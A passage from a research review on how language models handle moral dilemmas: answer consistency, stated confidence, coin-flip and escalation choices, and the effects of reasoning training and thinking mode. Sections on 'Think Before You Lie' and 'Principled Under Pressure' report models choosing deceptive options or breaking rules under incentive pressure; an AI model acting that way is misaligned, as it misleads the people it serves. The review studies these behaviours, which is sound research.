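Both models favoured the same option in all 14 pairs. Most of the gap between them comes from one pair, in which V3 always gave the kidney to the 18-year-old and R1 did so about two-thirds of the time. That difference was probably not due to chance, because it also appeared in two smaller tests of ten runs each, one at a lower sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and one at a higher. R1 split 8 to 2 both times, while V3 split 10 to 0 and 9 to 1.

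This evidence is still thin because it covers only one pair of models and 14 questions, and R1's training differs from V3's in more than RLVR. R1 also writes out its reasoning before each choice, which gives separate runs more opportunity to diverge. Its extra variation might come from the length of its answers rather than from lower confidence in its choices.

OpenAI's o3-mini is another reasoning model that is undecided on moral questions. On *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of moral decisions by models acting as agents, o3-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 had among the lowest scores for certainty, and the researchers describe both models' decisions as close to random. They had no version of o3-mini from before its reasoning training, so they couldn't measure the effect of that training.

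### Disagreement among people and doubt in one judge

The gap between 17.31% for people and a few percent for models looks like evidence of overconfidence. But the human figure describes many people who each answered once, while each model's figure describes a single respondent who answered 60 times. These are different quantities. Suppose judge $i$ would choose patient A with probability $p_i$ if asked repeatedly, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all judges. The variance of the answers then has two parts:

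$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{E}\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The variance in a crowd's answers combines disagreement between judges with wavering within each judge. If 80 people in 100 would always choose A and 20 would always choose B, the variance is 0.16, all from disagreement. If each of the 100 would choose A on 80% of occasions, it is still 0.16, but all from wavering. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. Repeated runs of a model measure only wavering, so even a perfectly humanlike model could look far too consistent compared with a crowd. A closer comparison would ask the same person to choose between the same two options many times.

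Dickerson and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that people will query a deployed model again and again, so the distribution of its answers is what matters. This is a good argument about consequences, because if many hospitals consulted one model, the same kind of patient would lose every time, whereas different human judges would sometimes decide otherwise. It is a weaker argument about confidence, because a model could recommend the same patient every time and still describe the choice as close and one on which reasonable people would differ.

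The same difficulty affects larger comparisons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas with the distribution of human judgments on each, and found that models reproduced that distribution only where people largely agreed. Any respondent with fixed opinions would show this pattern. If a model always gives the majority's answer, its distance from the human distribution, as Baan and colleagues define it, equals the share of people in the minority, which is 0.05 when people divide 95 to 5 and 0.40 when they divide 60 to 40. The distance grows with disagreement even though the model's behavior does not change.

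### Flipping a coin or asking a human

Dickerson and colleagues came closer to measuring doubt in a single judge by adding a third option, flipping a coin, to the 14 pairs. People chose to flip the coin on most pairs. The models rarely did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the rest. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models.

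Of the two DeepSeek models, R1 looks more decisive on this test, even though its answers had varied more. R1 never chose the coin flip at either the low or the high temperature, while V3 sometimes did. With each pair presented in a fresh conversation, V3 chose the coin flip every time for one pair of patients who differed only in their drinking.

However, a respondent might decline to flip a coin without being confident, because they think it wrong to let chance decide who lives. People may also choose the coin for reasons other than doubt. Hosseini, who led the kidney study, suggested to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, that they may do it to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

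Models behave very differently when they can hand the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, used dilemmas from Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The model first predicted which group the car should save, judged by human preferences. It then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a human. Six models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, escalated at least 97% of these dilemmas, but in the kidney study it, like R1, never chose the coin at the low or high temperature.

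DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognise ethical dilemmas as inherently uncertain. For some of the models, a general tendency to escalate would explain the results equally well. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B also escalated most cases in ordinary tasks such as loan approval, even when told that predictions were highly accurate.

The small Qwen3.5-9B is more informative. On the ordinary tasks, it tended to act whenever expected accuracy was above about 56%, and it usually overestimated its own accuracy. Yet it escalated about 70% of the moral dilemmas. Its predictions of human choices in those dilemmas were right only 52% to 61% of the time, which is close to the 56% threshold. It may therefore have escalated because the choices were hard to predict, without treating the moral question itself as open.

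### Fine-tuning on human decisions

Language models can learn through fine-tuning to choose a coin flip instead of one of two patients. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. They trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten. Qwen3-14B improved the most. Its accuracy at predicting a person's decision rose from 58.0% to 76.7% when there were two options, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when people could also flip a coin. After fine-tuning, it was about as accurate as simple classifiers that the researchers fitted to the same data.

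Before fine-tuning, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of their coin flips fell on pairs where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. The researchers interpret this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate.

The data may make that failure hard to avoid. Each person saw a different set of pairs, so a typical test question records whether one person hesitated, not how many people would. Suppose a quarter of people would flip a coin on any given pair. A model that also flips a coin a quarter of the time would match the human rate of indecision, but it would miss 75% of the human coin flips, and 75% of its own would fall on pairs where the person had made a choice. To test whether a model hesitates on the same pairs as people do, researchers would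 need many people's answers to each pair.

### Stated confidence on trolley cases

A model's stated confidence and its verdict can also vary independently. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave that model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In 15 versions they varied the means, such as a lever, a bribe or a military order. In the other 16 they varied who the people were, for instance five strangers against the user's sibling. They kept one response to each version and recorded its verdict and confidence out of 10.

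Nineteen responses recommended intervening and one recommended doing nothing. The other 11 gave no definite recommendation, typically setting out the argument for saving five and then leaving the decision to the reader's values. Every response nonetheless stated a confidence between 6 and 9:

| Response | Number | Confidence of 8 or 9 | Confidence of 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option | 20 | 20 | 0 |
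| No definite recommendation | 11 | 7 | 4 |

The ratings are somewhat informative, since all four of the lower ones came from responses without a verdict. But the model also gave no verdict in seven responses where it rated its confidence at 8 or 9, including its response to the standard lever case. It isn't clear what the model was confident about. It may have been rating the quality of its analysis, or the utilitarian argument it had described without adopting. These responses would count as confident in a study that recorded only ratings, but as abstentions in one that recorded only verdicts.

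Several of the 11 leaned strongly towards intervening, so a looser rule for coding verdicts would have reduced that number. The results come from a single response per case by one small, non-reasoning model, so they show that the two measures can conflict but not how often they do.

Models can agree on a verdict without all being confident in it. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five frontier models judged it permissible to pull the lever in the standard trolley problem, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence at only 3 out of 5.

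## Contested judgments before and after reasoning training

No published experiment seems to have trained a model with RLVR on mathematics or code alone and compared its confidence on moral dilemmas before and after. The evidence that such training affects confidence on contested questions is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from studies that tested something other than moral confidence, or that compared models that differed in more than the training reward.

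The models needed for a direct test already exist. Ettinger and colleagues released RL-Zero, a set of models trained with RLVR directly after pretraining, with separate versions for mathematics and code. A researcher could give the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios to the base model and the mathematics version, in all six question forms, and compare answer entropy. If entropy were lower in the mathematics version, the mathematics training would be the only available explanation.

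### Why finished models are a poor substitute

How a company's reasoning models compare with its other models depends on the dilemma. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on two classic dilemmas, each worded four ways. The first was the standard trolley case with a lever. The second was the footbridge case, in which saving five people requires pushing someone to their death.

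The reasoning models were more decisive than GPT-4o on the trolley case. They endorsed pulling the lever in 86% to 100% of answers under every wording. GPT-4o did so in 99% or 100% of answers under two wordings but only 14% under the other two, where it mostly refused or gave no clear answer.

The pattern reversed in the footbridge case. GPT-4o rejected pushing in at least 97% of answers under every wording. When the prompt described the case in full, o3-mini endorsed pushing 71% of the time. With the same prompt, o3 endorsed it 43% of the time and refused to answer 30% of the time.

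These models differ in far more than their reasoning training, and even a single model's answers can change without further training. Himmelreich sent the same trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o nine days apart, and its endorsements fell from 30% to 14%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the software around the model. Researchers can avoid such software changes by running open checkpoints themselves.

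### Moral choices around the RLVR stage

The closest checkpoint comparison is in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tested whether models act against their own moral judgment under pressure. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that protects several jobs depends on reporting less than 30 minutes. The model either plays the employee who enters the figure or judges, as an outsider, what the employee should do. A twin scenario removes the incentive.

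Let $p_D$ be the probability of the rule-breaking option when the model acts, and $p_J$ its probability when the model judges. The effect of the incentive is

$$E = (p_D - p_J) - (p_D^{\text{twin}} - p_J^{\text{twin}}).$$

Over 586 scenarios, $E$ was 0.015 for Olmo 3 Instruct after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training left it almost unchanged, and RLVR added 0.004. RLVR also made the model's probabilities more extreme in general, and after a correction for that, the increase in $E$ was indistinguishable from zero. Tulu 3 showed no detectable effect of the incentive at any of its three training stages.

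The more extreme probabilities are the closest result here to a before-and-after measure of moral confidence, and they suggest that it increased. But Reblitz-Richardson built each scenario around a norm that one option breaks, and outside raters mostly agreed about which option was right, so greater certainty that, for example, an employee shouldn't falsify a waiting time isn't a fault. Olmo's RLVR stage also includes general chat, so the change can't be attributed to training on mathematics and code alone.

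A direct test would also need to control the prompt format. A base model can only continue plain text, while later checkpoints use a chat format. With no incentive in either format, acting rather than judging made Olmo 3 Instruct slightly less inclined towards the rule-breaking option in plain text and slightly more inclined towards it in chat format. A change of format could therefore be mistaken for an effect of training.

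In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the mathematics version of RL-Zero gave unsafe answers to 39.2% of the prompts in one safety benchmark, compared with 35.4% for the base model, but showed no such rise on a second. Training on mathematics may therefore slightly change behaviour in other areas, although a rise in unsafe answers does not show greater certainty about ethics.

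Code training offers another partial comparison. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on either coding or general helpfulness, then had another language model rate its moral reasoning in 201 uncertain situations. After GRPO, the ratings were 25.9% for coding and 28.0% for helpfulness, compared with 51.2% and 52.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Because the ratings were similar for both subjects, the training method or its settings probably mattered more than the code. The reward came from a learned reward model, so this wasn't RLVR.

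These ratings measure the quality of moral reasoning, which is a poor indicator of confidence. On the English questions, the model fine-tuned on code scored higher than the one fine-tuned on helpfulness for "epistemic humility" (93% to 50%) but lower for "intellectual humility" (40% to 73%).

### Predicting how people will disagree

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of reasoning models and human disagreement, though it isn't about dilemmas. The researchers asked models to predict what share of people would apply a given label to a text. They used five datasets: one on hate speech, one on which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, and three on whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion.

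The researchers paired DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions with instruction-tuned models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models answered either directly or after a prompt to reason step by step. Every prompt included the guidelines that the human annotators had followed and asked the model to consider possible disagreement.

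The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. The first is the average distance between the predicted and actual shares, which for two labels is the same as the distance that Baan and colleagues proposed. The second asks whether a model knows which texts divide people. If a share $p$ of people apply a label, the variance of their answers is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at an even split. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual variances. An invented example with three posts shows how the two can come apart:

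| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Average distance | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who call it hateful | 50% | 80% | 100% | | |
| Model A's prediction | 70% | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Model B's prediction | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Model B predicts exactly how divided people are about each post but picks the wrong majority on the last two. Model A's predictions are much closer to the actual shares, though they overstate how much people agree.

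Models predicted disagreement much better when they stated a percentage than when the researchers sampled ten answers and counted them, so the main results use stated percentages. On texts where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models came closer to the annotators' actual split in only 18% of the 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, the reasoning models did better in 62% of comparisons on average distance but in 40% on variance correlation.

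Instruction-tuned models did better with step-by-step prompting than when answering directly in 70% of comparisons on the divisive texts. Making the reasoning models think longer produced no significant gain on those texts.

The figure of 18% needs care, because the result depends heavily on which instruction-tuned model serves as the baseline. These are the average distances on divisive texts when the prompt contained no worked examples (lower is better):

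| Dataset | Instruction-tuned, direct answer | Instruction-tuned, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did worse than step-by-step prompting on all five datasets, but better than direct answers on four. With five worked examples in the prompt, they again did worse than step-by-step prompting on every dataset, and better than direct answers on only one. The 18% figure therefore probably reflects mostly the comparison with step-by-step prompting. On this evidence, long reasoning does not provide a benefit that ordinary reasoning does. The evidence is weaker that reasoning training removed an ability the models would otherwise have had.

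On the divisive texts, the true share was always between a third and two-thirds, so a model that answered "50%" every time would never have been off by more than 0.17. Every average in the table is worse than that, whereas ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers had trained on thousands of human labels, had an average error below 0.17 on four of the five datasets. Low error on these texts mostly requires predicting a close split, so the measure is something like a test of hedging.

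### "Everyone will follow the guideline"

To find out why reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read the responses of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, to 40 texts on which their predictions differed. They found that in 85% of cases, R1's responses focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way. V3's responses focused more on annotators' differing backgrounds, although the prompts were identical.

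Suppose the guideline defines hate speech as an attack on a group's dignity, and a post mocks one politician's religion. A model reasoning in the first way might classify the target as an individual and predict that almost nobody will call the post hateful. A model reasoning in the second way would consider whether readers who share the religion might see the post as an attack on them too.

Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code makes a model focus on the objective parts of a prompt. This is plausible, since a mathematics problem has one correct reading and everyone who follows the rules should reach the same answer. But they chose the texts because the two models disagreed about them, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how often the habit occurs in general. They also didn't test whether removing the assumption from the reasoning would improve the predictions.

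### From annotation to ethics

Judging hate speech is the closest of these tasks to ethics, because people's judgments depend partly on their values. Still, the annotators had shared written rules, so a model could reasonably, if wrongly, predict that they would agree. A person deciding whether to report a friend has no such rules. A model would make the equivalent mistake there if it picked a principle, such as honesty, and treated it as if everyone gave it the same weight. Nobody has shown that reasoning training makes models do this.

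Attributing the result to RLVR is also difficult. The reasoning models at four of the five sizes, which account for 40 of the 50 comparisons, were distilled and had not gone through RLVR themselves. Only the 671-billion-parameter R1 had, and its training differs from V3's in other ways. Larger reasoning models did better on divisive texts in eight of ten combinations of dataset and prompt, so R1 may have had less difficulty with them than its distilled versions.

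The study also measures how well a model predicts disagreement, which may not reflect how sure the model is of its own view. Ni and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why their results don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were better at judging their own accuracy.

### A broader test of predicted opinions

No one seems to have directly replicated Ni and colleagues' study, but a larger benchmark complicates its findings. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets, including surveys, economic choices and the Moral Machine dilemmas. A model scores 100 if it exactly predicts the share of people who chose each option, and 0 if it does no better than predicting an equal split.

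On SimBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.5 and V3-0324, an updated V3, scored 32.9. A reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5, while higher reasoning effort raised o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. Reasoning therefore made little difference overall. This is compatible with the results of Ni and colleagues, who found a clear deficit only on texts on which people were closely divided, because SimBench scores average over all questions.

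Asking for the answers of a particular group, such as religious people or older people, reduced R1's score by 3.8 points and V3's by 1.3. Claude lost 4.6 points with reasoning and 3.1 without. This fits their explanation, because a model that predicts the same standard for everyone would do worse when asked about a particular group. However, GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, lost 3.9 points, so reasoning can't be the only cause.

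Hu and colleagues found a much clearer pattern when they compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (roughly a 76 to 24 split between two options). On the most divisive questions, the base models did better. Part of the difference might come from the method, because the researchers read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Still, the result is a reason not to blame RLVR for every failure to predict a close split, since ordinary instruction tuning can also cause such failures.

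### Where the range of answers narrows

Another way to look for spillover is to check whether a model's answers on contested topics become more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the RL-Zero models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from PRISM, a dataset used to study differences in people's values, and measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. A distance of 0 means all the answers say the same thing.

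| Checkpoint | Distance between answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 |
| Base model + RLVR on mathematics | 0.393 |
| Base model + RLVR on code | 0.367 |
| Base model + fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 0.100 |
| The same, after preference training | 0.089 |
| The same, after RLVR | 0.091 |

RLVR on mathematics reduced the variety of answers by 4%, and RLVR on code by 10%. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces reduced it by 75%, and the later RLVR stage hardly changed it. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 also ended with a variety score of 0.090, and only 0.006 of its decline occurred during RLVR. The answers of RL-Zero models trained for more steps were no less varied, scoring 0.398 for the mathematics model and 0.394 for the code model.

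This is the best available evidence against strong spillover from RLVR, but it may understate the effect. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems per attempt, compared with 56% for the base model. If the training barely improved mathematics under these test conditions, its small effect on everything else is less surprising, and more intensive RLVR could have a larger effect.

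The distance also measures meaning in general, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that it can't show which viewpoints a model has lost. Sixteen answers could all oppose euthanasia for different reasons, or take opposite sides in similar language. On a separate measure, answers from the reasoning version of Olmo 3 still showed more contradiction than agreement. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence. Some of the base model's variety probably had little value, since a language-model judge preferred the finished models' answers on PRISM to the base model's more than 80% of the time.

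The large drop in variety came from imitating only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow range of sources, and the results for Olmo 3's Instruct version support that explanation. This version started from the already narrowed checkpoint, but its variety rose from 0.100 to 0.141 after fine-tuning on a broader collection of data. However, both teacher models are reasoning models, so the student might have inherited narrowness that RLVR had produced in them. Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning one student on traces from RLVR-trained teachers and another on traces from equally few teachers without RLVR.

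The same uncertainty affects Ni and colleagues' results, because their distilled models had learned from R1 alone. If imitating a single teacher narrows the range of human answers a model predicts, those models could have failed to predict disagreement even if RLVR had not impaired this ability.

### What the reward favours

Training narrows opinions quickly when it rewards one side of a value disagreement. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models towards one end of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. The preference carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training data, and to open-ended answers.

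Their account of reward-based training explains why a slight preference can have such a large effect. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward, the ideal trained model gives it a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that training holds the model less closely to its starting point. Suppose two opinions begin at 50% each and one earns 0.1 more reward. At $\beta = 10$ its share rises to 73%, and at $\beta = 50$ to more than 99%. If the rewards are equal, the split stays at 50/50 however large $\beta$ becomes.

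RLVR on mathematics never compares moral opinions, so it doesn't directly favor either side. Any narrowing would have to come through the weights that mathematical and moral answers share, which the formula does not include. A large effect is therefore less likely from mathematics than from preference training, where people or other models may well reward particular moral views.

Dierking and colleagues also found that their models became worse at recognising which answer expressed the opposing value. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the models' ability to adopt that value when asked and left their default opinions mostly unchanged.

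RLVR can broaden the range of views in a model's reasoning when the checked answers come from data on values and opinions. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a small Llama model trained with RLVR to answer from specified perspectives considered more viewpoints in its reasoning. But reinforcement learning on moral material can also have the opposite effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), models that learned from their own assessments of moral arguments became "decisive but pliable". The tests included MoralChoice with the order of the two actions reversed, and everyday advice posts in which a model could simply side with the narrator. A model that gives the same verdict in either order may still abandon it when the user takes the other side.

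## Moral judgments with thinking mode on and off

Asking one model the same moral question with thinking mode on and off tests the effect of reasoning, but not the effect of the RLVR training that taught the model to reason, because the model has had that training even when thinking is off.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The figures are the share of samples in which a model gives its most common verdict on a dilemma:

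| | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 70% | 72% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 91% |

A researcher who switched thinking on and off in the finished model would see only the bottom row, where the difference is one point, even though training had added about 20 points in both columns. The comparison would be more informative if RLVR had changed only how the model reasons. The effect of training would then appear when thinking was on, though mixed with any effect reasoning already had before training.

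### One hundred scenarios in two modes

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur gave 100 scenarios to five models, three times in each mode. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboo violations, and current disputes such as editing the genes of embryos. Each reply had to contain a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, an ethical framework such as "utilitarian", and a few sentences of reasons. Madur took the majority of the three judgments in each mode as the model's verdict on a scenario.

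| Model | Reasoning tokens per call | Verdict changed with thinking | Framework changed with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, so its 1% is weak evidence of what long reasoning would do. Gemini's figure is also hard to interpret, because its thinking can't be switched off completely and Madur had to compare minimal thinking with low thinking.

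Some verdicts would have changed even if thinking had no effect. Suppose a model gives one verdict in 60% of samples. Two majority votes of three samples each would then disagree 46% of the time, so ten such scenarios would produce four or five apparent changes. They would also produce about seven sets of three with mixed judgments in each mode, which is the most that Madur saw for any model in either mode. Chance could explain the changes for Claude and Gemini, and some of the changes for the other models.

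The wording of the task can matter more than thinking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and varied the instructions, such as by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Verdicts under different structured formats matched only 67.6% of the time. The models had five verdicts to choose from instead of two, which left more room for disagreement, but the same model given the same prompt three times gave inconsistent verdicts on only 4% to 13% of conflicts.

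Thinking also had little effect on how much the five models agreed with each other. Madur measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

The result differed for the 21 scenarios on which at least one model had dissented with thinking off. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, the average number that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking on. The p-value was 0.026, but a standard correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the analysis would require a value below 0.0025.

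Selection could also have produced the rise. If some of the original disagreement was due to chance, it would tend to shrink on a second attempt, and some of the unanimous verdicts would stop being unanimous, as 4 of the 79 did. The disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and the others lost 16, for a net gain of only 11 pairs in 1,000.

If the convergence is real, people who consult different models about a disputed case will get a narrower range of verdicts. The question would be more settled in that sense, but this wouldn't mean that any single model had become more confident.

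Three of the five models also became more consistent when Madur changed details such as a person's class or nationality, but greater consistency isn't always an improvement. With thinking off, DeepSeek excused food theft by an unemployed parent and by a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not by a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. The professional differed in need as well as class, so the distinction may have been justified.

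### The missing comparison of confidence ratings

The paper doesn't report how the ratings from 1 to 5 changed with thinking, though they could have shown directly whether thinking makes models more confident on moral questions. It prints ratings only with sample answers in an appendix and leaves the analysis of confidence to separate data files.

In the sample answers, the models disagreed on the footbridge case. Four judged it wrong to push the stranger and rated their confidence at 4, while Gemini judged it permissible and rated its confidence at 5. These are single answers, but they show that models can be confident on opposite sides of a contested case.

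Agreement among the three samples can't replace the ratings. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step. A model that leaned 51 to 49 towards a verdict could give that verdict in all three samples. A changed verdict could also reflect only a tiny shift in those odds.

The post *how does reasoning affect ethical moral task results* describes a small experiment that tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 MoralChoice dilemmas, using four prompts with thinking on and off. The model's confidence fell as it reasoned more. However, two of the prompts told it to challenge its own first answer, so the fall might come from arguing the other side rather than from reasoning at greater length. On factual questions, too, considering alternatives seemed to account for most of the benefit of thinking.

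### When a lottery is a firm answer

Thinking had a clearer effect on some models in a study of scarce medical care. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, or to decide randomly. One patient had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs but had since stopped, and both had the same prospects. In an earlier experiment, 67.6% of people chose the patient with no such history, whereas most models nearly always decided randomly.

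Seven models answered in both modes. They decided randomly in 81.5% of answers with thinking off and 88.0% with it on. Most of the increase came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the patient without the habit 32.8% of the time with thinking off and 1.7% with it on, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose that patient at most 5% of the time in either mode, so their rates could not fall much.

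Again, the format mattered more. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation instead of one long session, random choices fell from 83% to 64% across all the models and modes.

A person can choose at random and still be certain about what is right. A parent with one ticket and two equally deserving children may toss a coin because they are sure that fairness requires it. Another parent may toss it because they can't work out which child has the better claim. A study that counted random choices as abstentions would miss this difference and conclude that thinking had made the models less sure, even if they were certain that a random choice was right.

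Hosseini and colleagues provide several reasons to think that the models were expressing a view about fairness:

- On a seven-point scale, the models gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that deciding by the patient's past habit would be unfair. People gave it 3.9.
- Five models chose the random option 79% of the time when its label was "decide randomly" and 74% when it was "flip a coin". They chose it only 59% of the time when the label was "decline to choose", which would have suited a model in doubt at least as well.
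- In a separate run, the researchers examined 279 answers that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of them, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then gave fairness as its reason for setting it aside.

The last figure is rough, because a keyword search classified the reasons and two of the five models gave a written explanation instead of their internal reasoning. The 59% is also consistent with some reluctance to decide. Still, a commitment to equal treatment would explain why models so often chose a lottery here but almost never flipped a coin in the earlier kidney study. The patients in that study differed in age, dependents and health, so the models had other grounds for choosing.

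Assuming that DeepSeek-V4-Pro never chose the patient with the harmful habit, thinking made it settle almost entirely on one answer, and its answer entropy across all versions of the case fell from about 0.91 bits to 0.12. Some of the original spread may have been reasonable, since the versions differed in whether the patient could have known the risks. Thinking also made the seven models hold the patient more responsible, by 0.36 points out of 5 for the illness and 0.56 for missing out on treatment, but it did not make them more willing to let blame decide who got the kidney.

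### Deliberating about honesty

Reasoning can also push a model towards one side of a dilemma. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an honest and a deceptive option when honesty had a downside. In one scenario, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The researchers measured the probability of each option when the model answered immediately and after it had reasoned for up to 64 sentences. Most of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models that reasoned because they were prompted to.

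The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning usually made the honest option more probable, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also increased honesty in Gemini 3 Flash, which has a thinking mode, but the amount of thinking hardly mattered. In the experiments the researchers cite, people show the opposite pattern and become more honest under time pressure.

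Nearly half of the deceptive choices followed reasoning that seemed to be heading towards honesty. Gemini 3 Flash predicted each choice from the reasoning of another model, Gemma 3 27B, cut off before it revealed the decision. Gemini was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest and 53% when it was deceptive. The reasoning was more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53% as chance. At these rates, out of 100 honest and 100 deceptive choices, Gemini would predict deception 56 times and be right 53 times.

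Much of this reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons, yet Gemma gave its final choice a probability above 0.9. Balanced reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model is uncertain about its answer.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones and that reasoning moves models away from them. Deceptive answers did change more often when the researchers reworded the prompt or sampled again, but some of that difference arises because deceptive answers are rarer. If 80% of answers are honest and a model answers each scenario twice, changes from honest to deceptive should be as common as changes in the other direction. Because there are only a quarter as many deceptive answers, their rate of change is four times as high.

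Another test, which avoids this problem, blended the internal activations from pairs of runs that ended in the same choice. For Gemma 3 12B, the blend no longer produced that choice in about one in six deceptive pairs, but it did in every honest pair. For the small Qwen3 model, the blend produced the shared choice for every pair unless the researchers added noise.

In this study, reasoning mostly settled questions in favour of honesty. That is welcome when the dishonest option is taking credit for a colleague's work, but some dilemmas are harder. In one, a woman must decide whether to hide her pregnancy from a community that would shun her. The researchers label hiding it deceptive, but many people would defend it, so a model that became surer of the honest option there could be overconfident.

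Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pull towards written rules. Two of the models studied, Olmo 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes broke a rule under pressure after judging that breaking it was wrong. They were less likely to break the rule if they first reasoned about the stakes than if they first did an equally long task without moral content, so the subject of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

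The study also included cases in which following a rule about getting approval would harm someone who wasn't present, a conflict that can be a real moral question. Reasoning still moved Olmo and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, towards the rule. In Llama, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its earlier size, and the model turned to contacting the person who could give approval.

### Reasoning after the decision

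If a model's answer is determined before its reasoning begins, the reasoning can't lead it to reconsider. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this "post-hoc reasoning." Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations.

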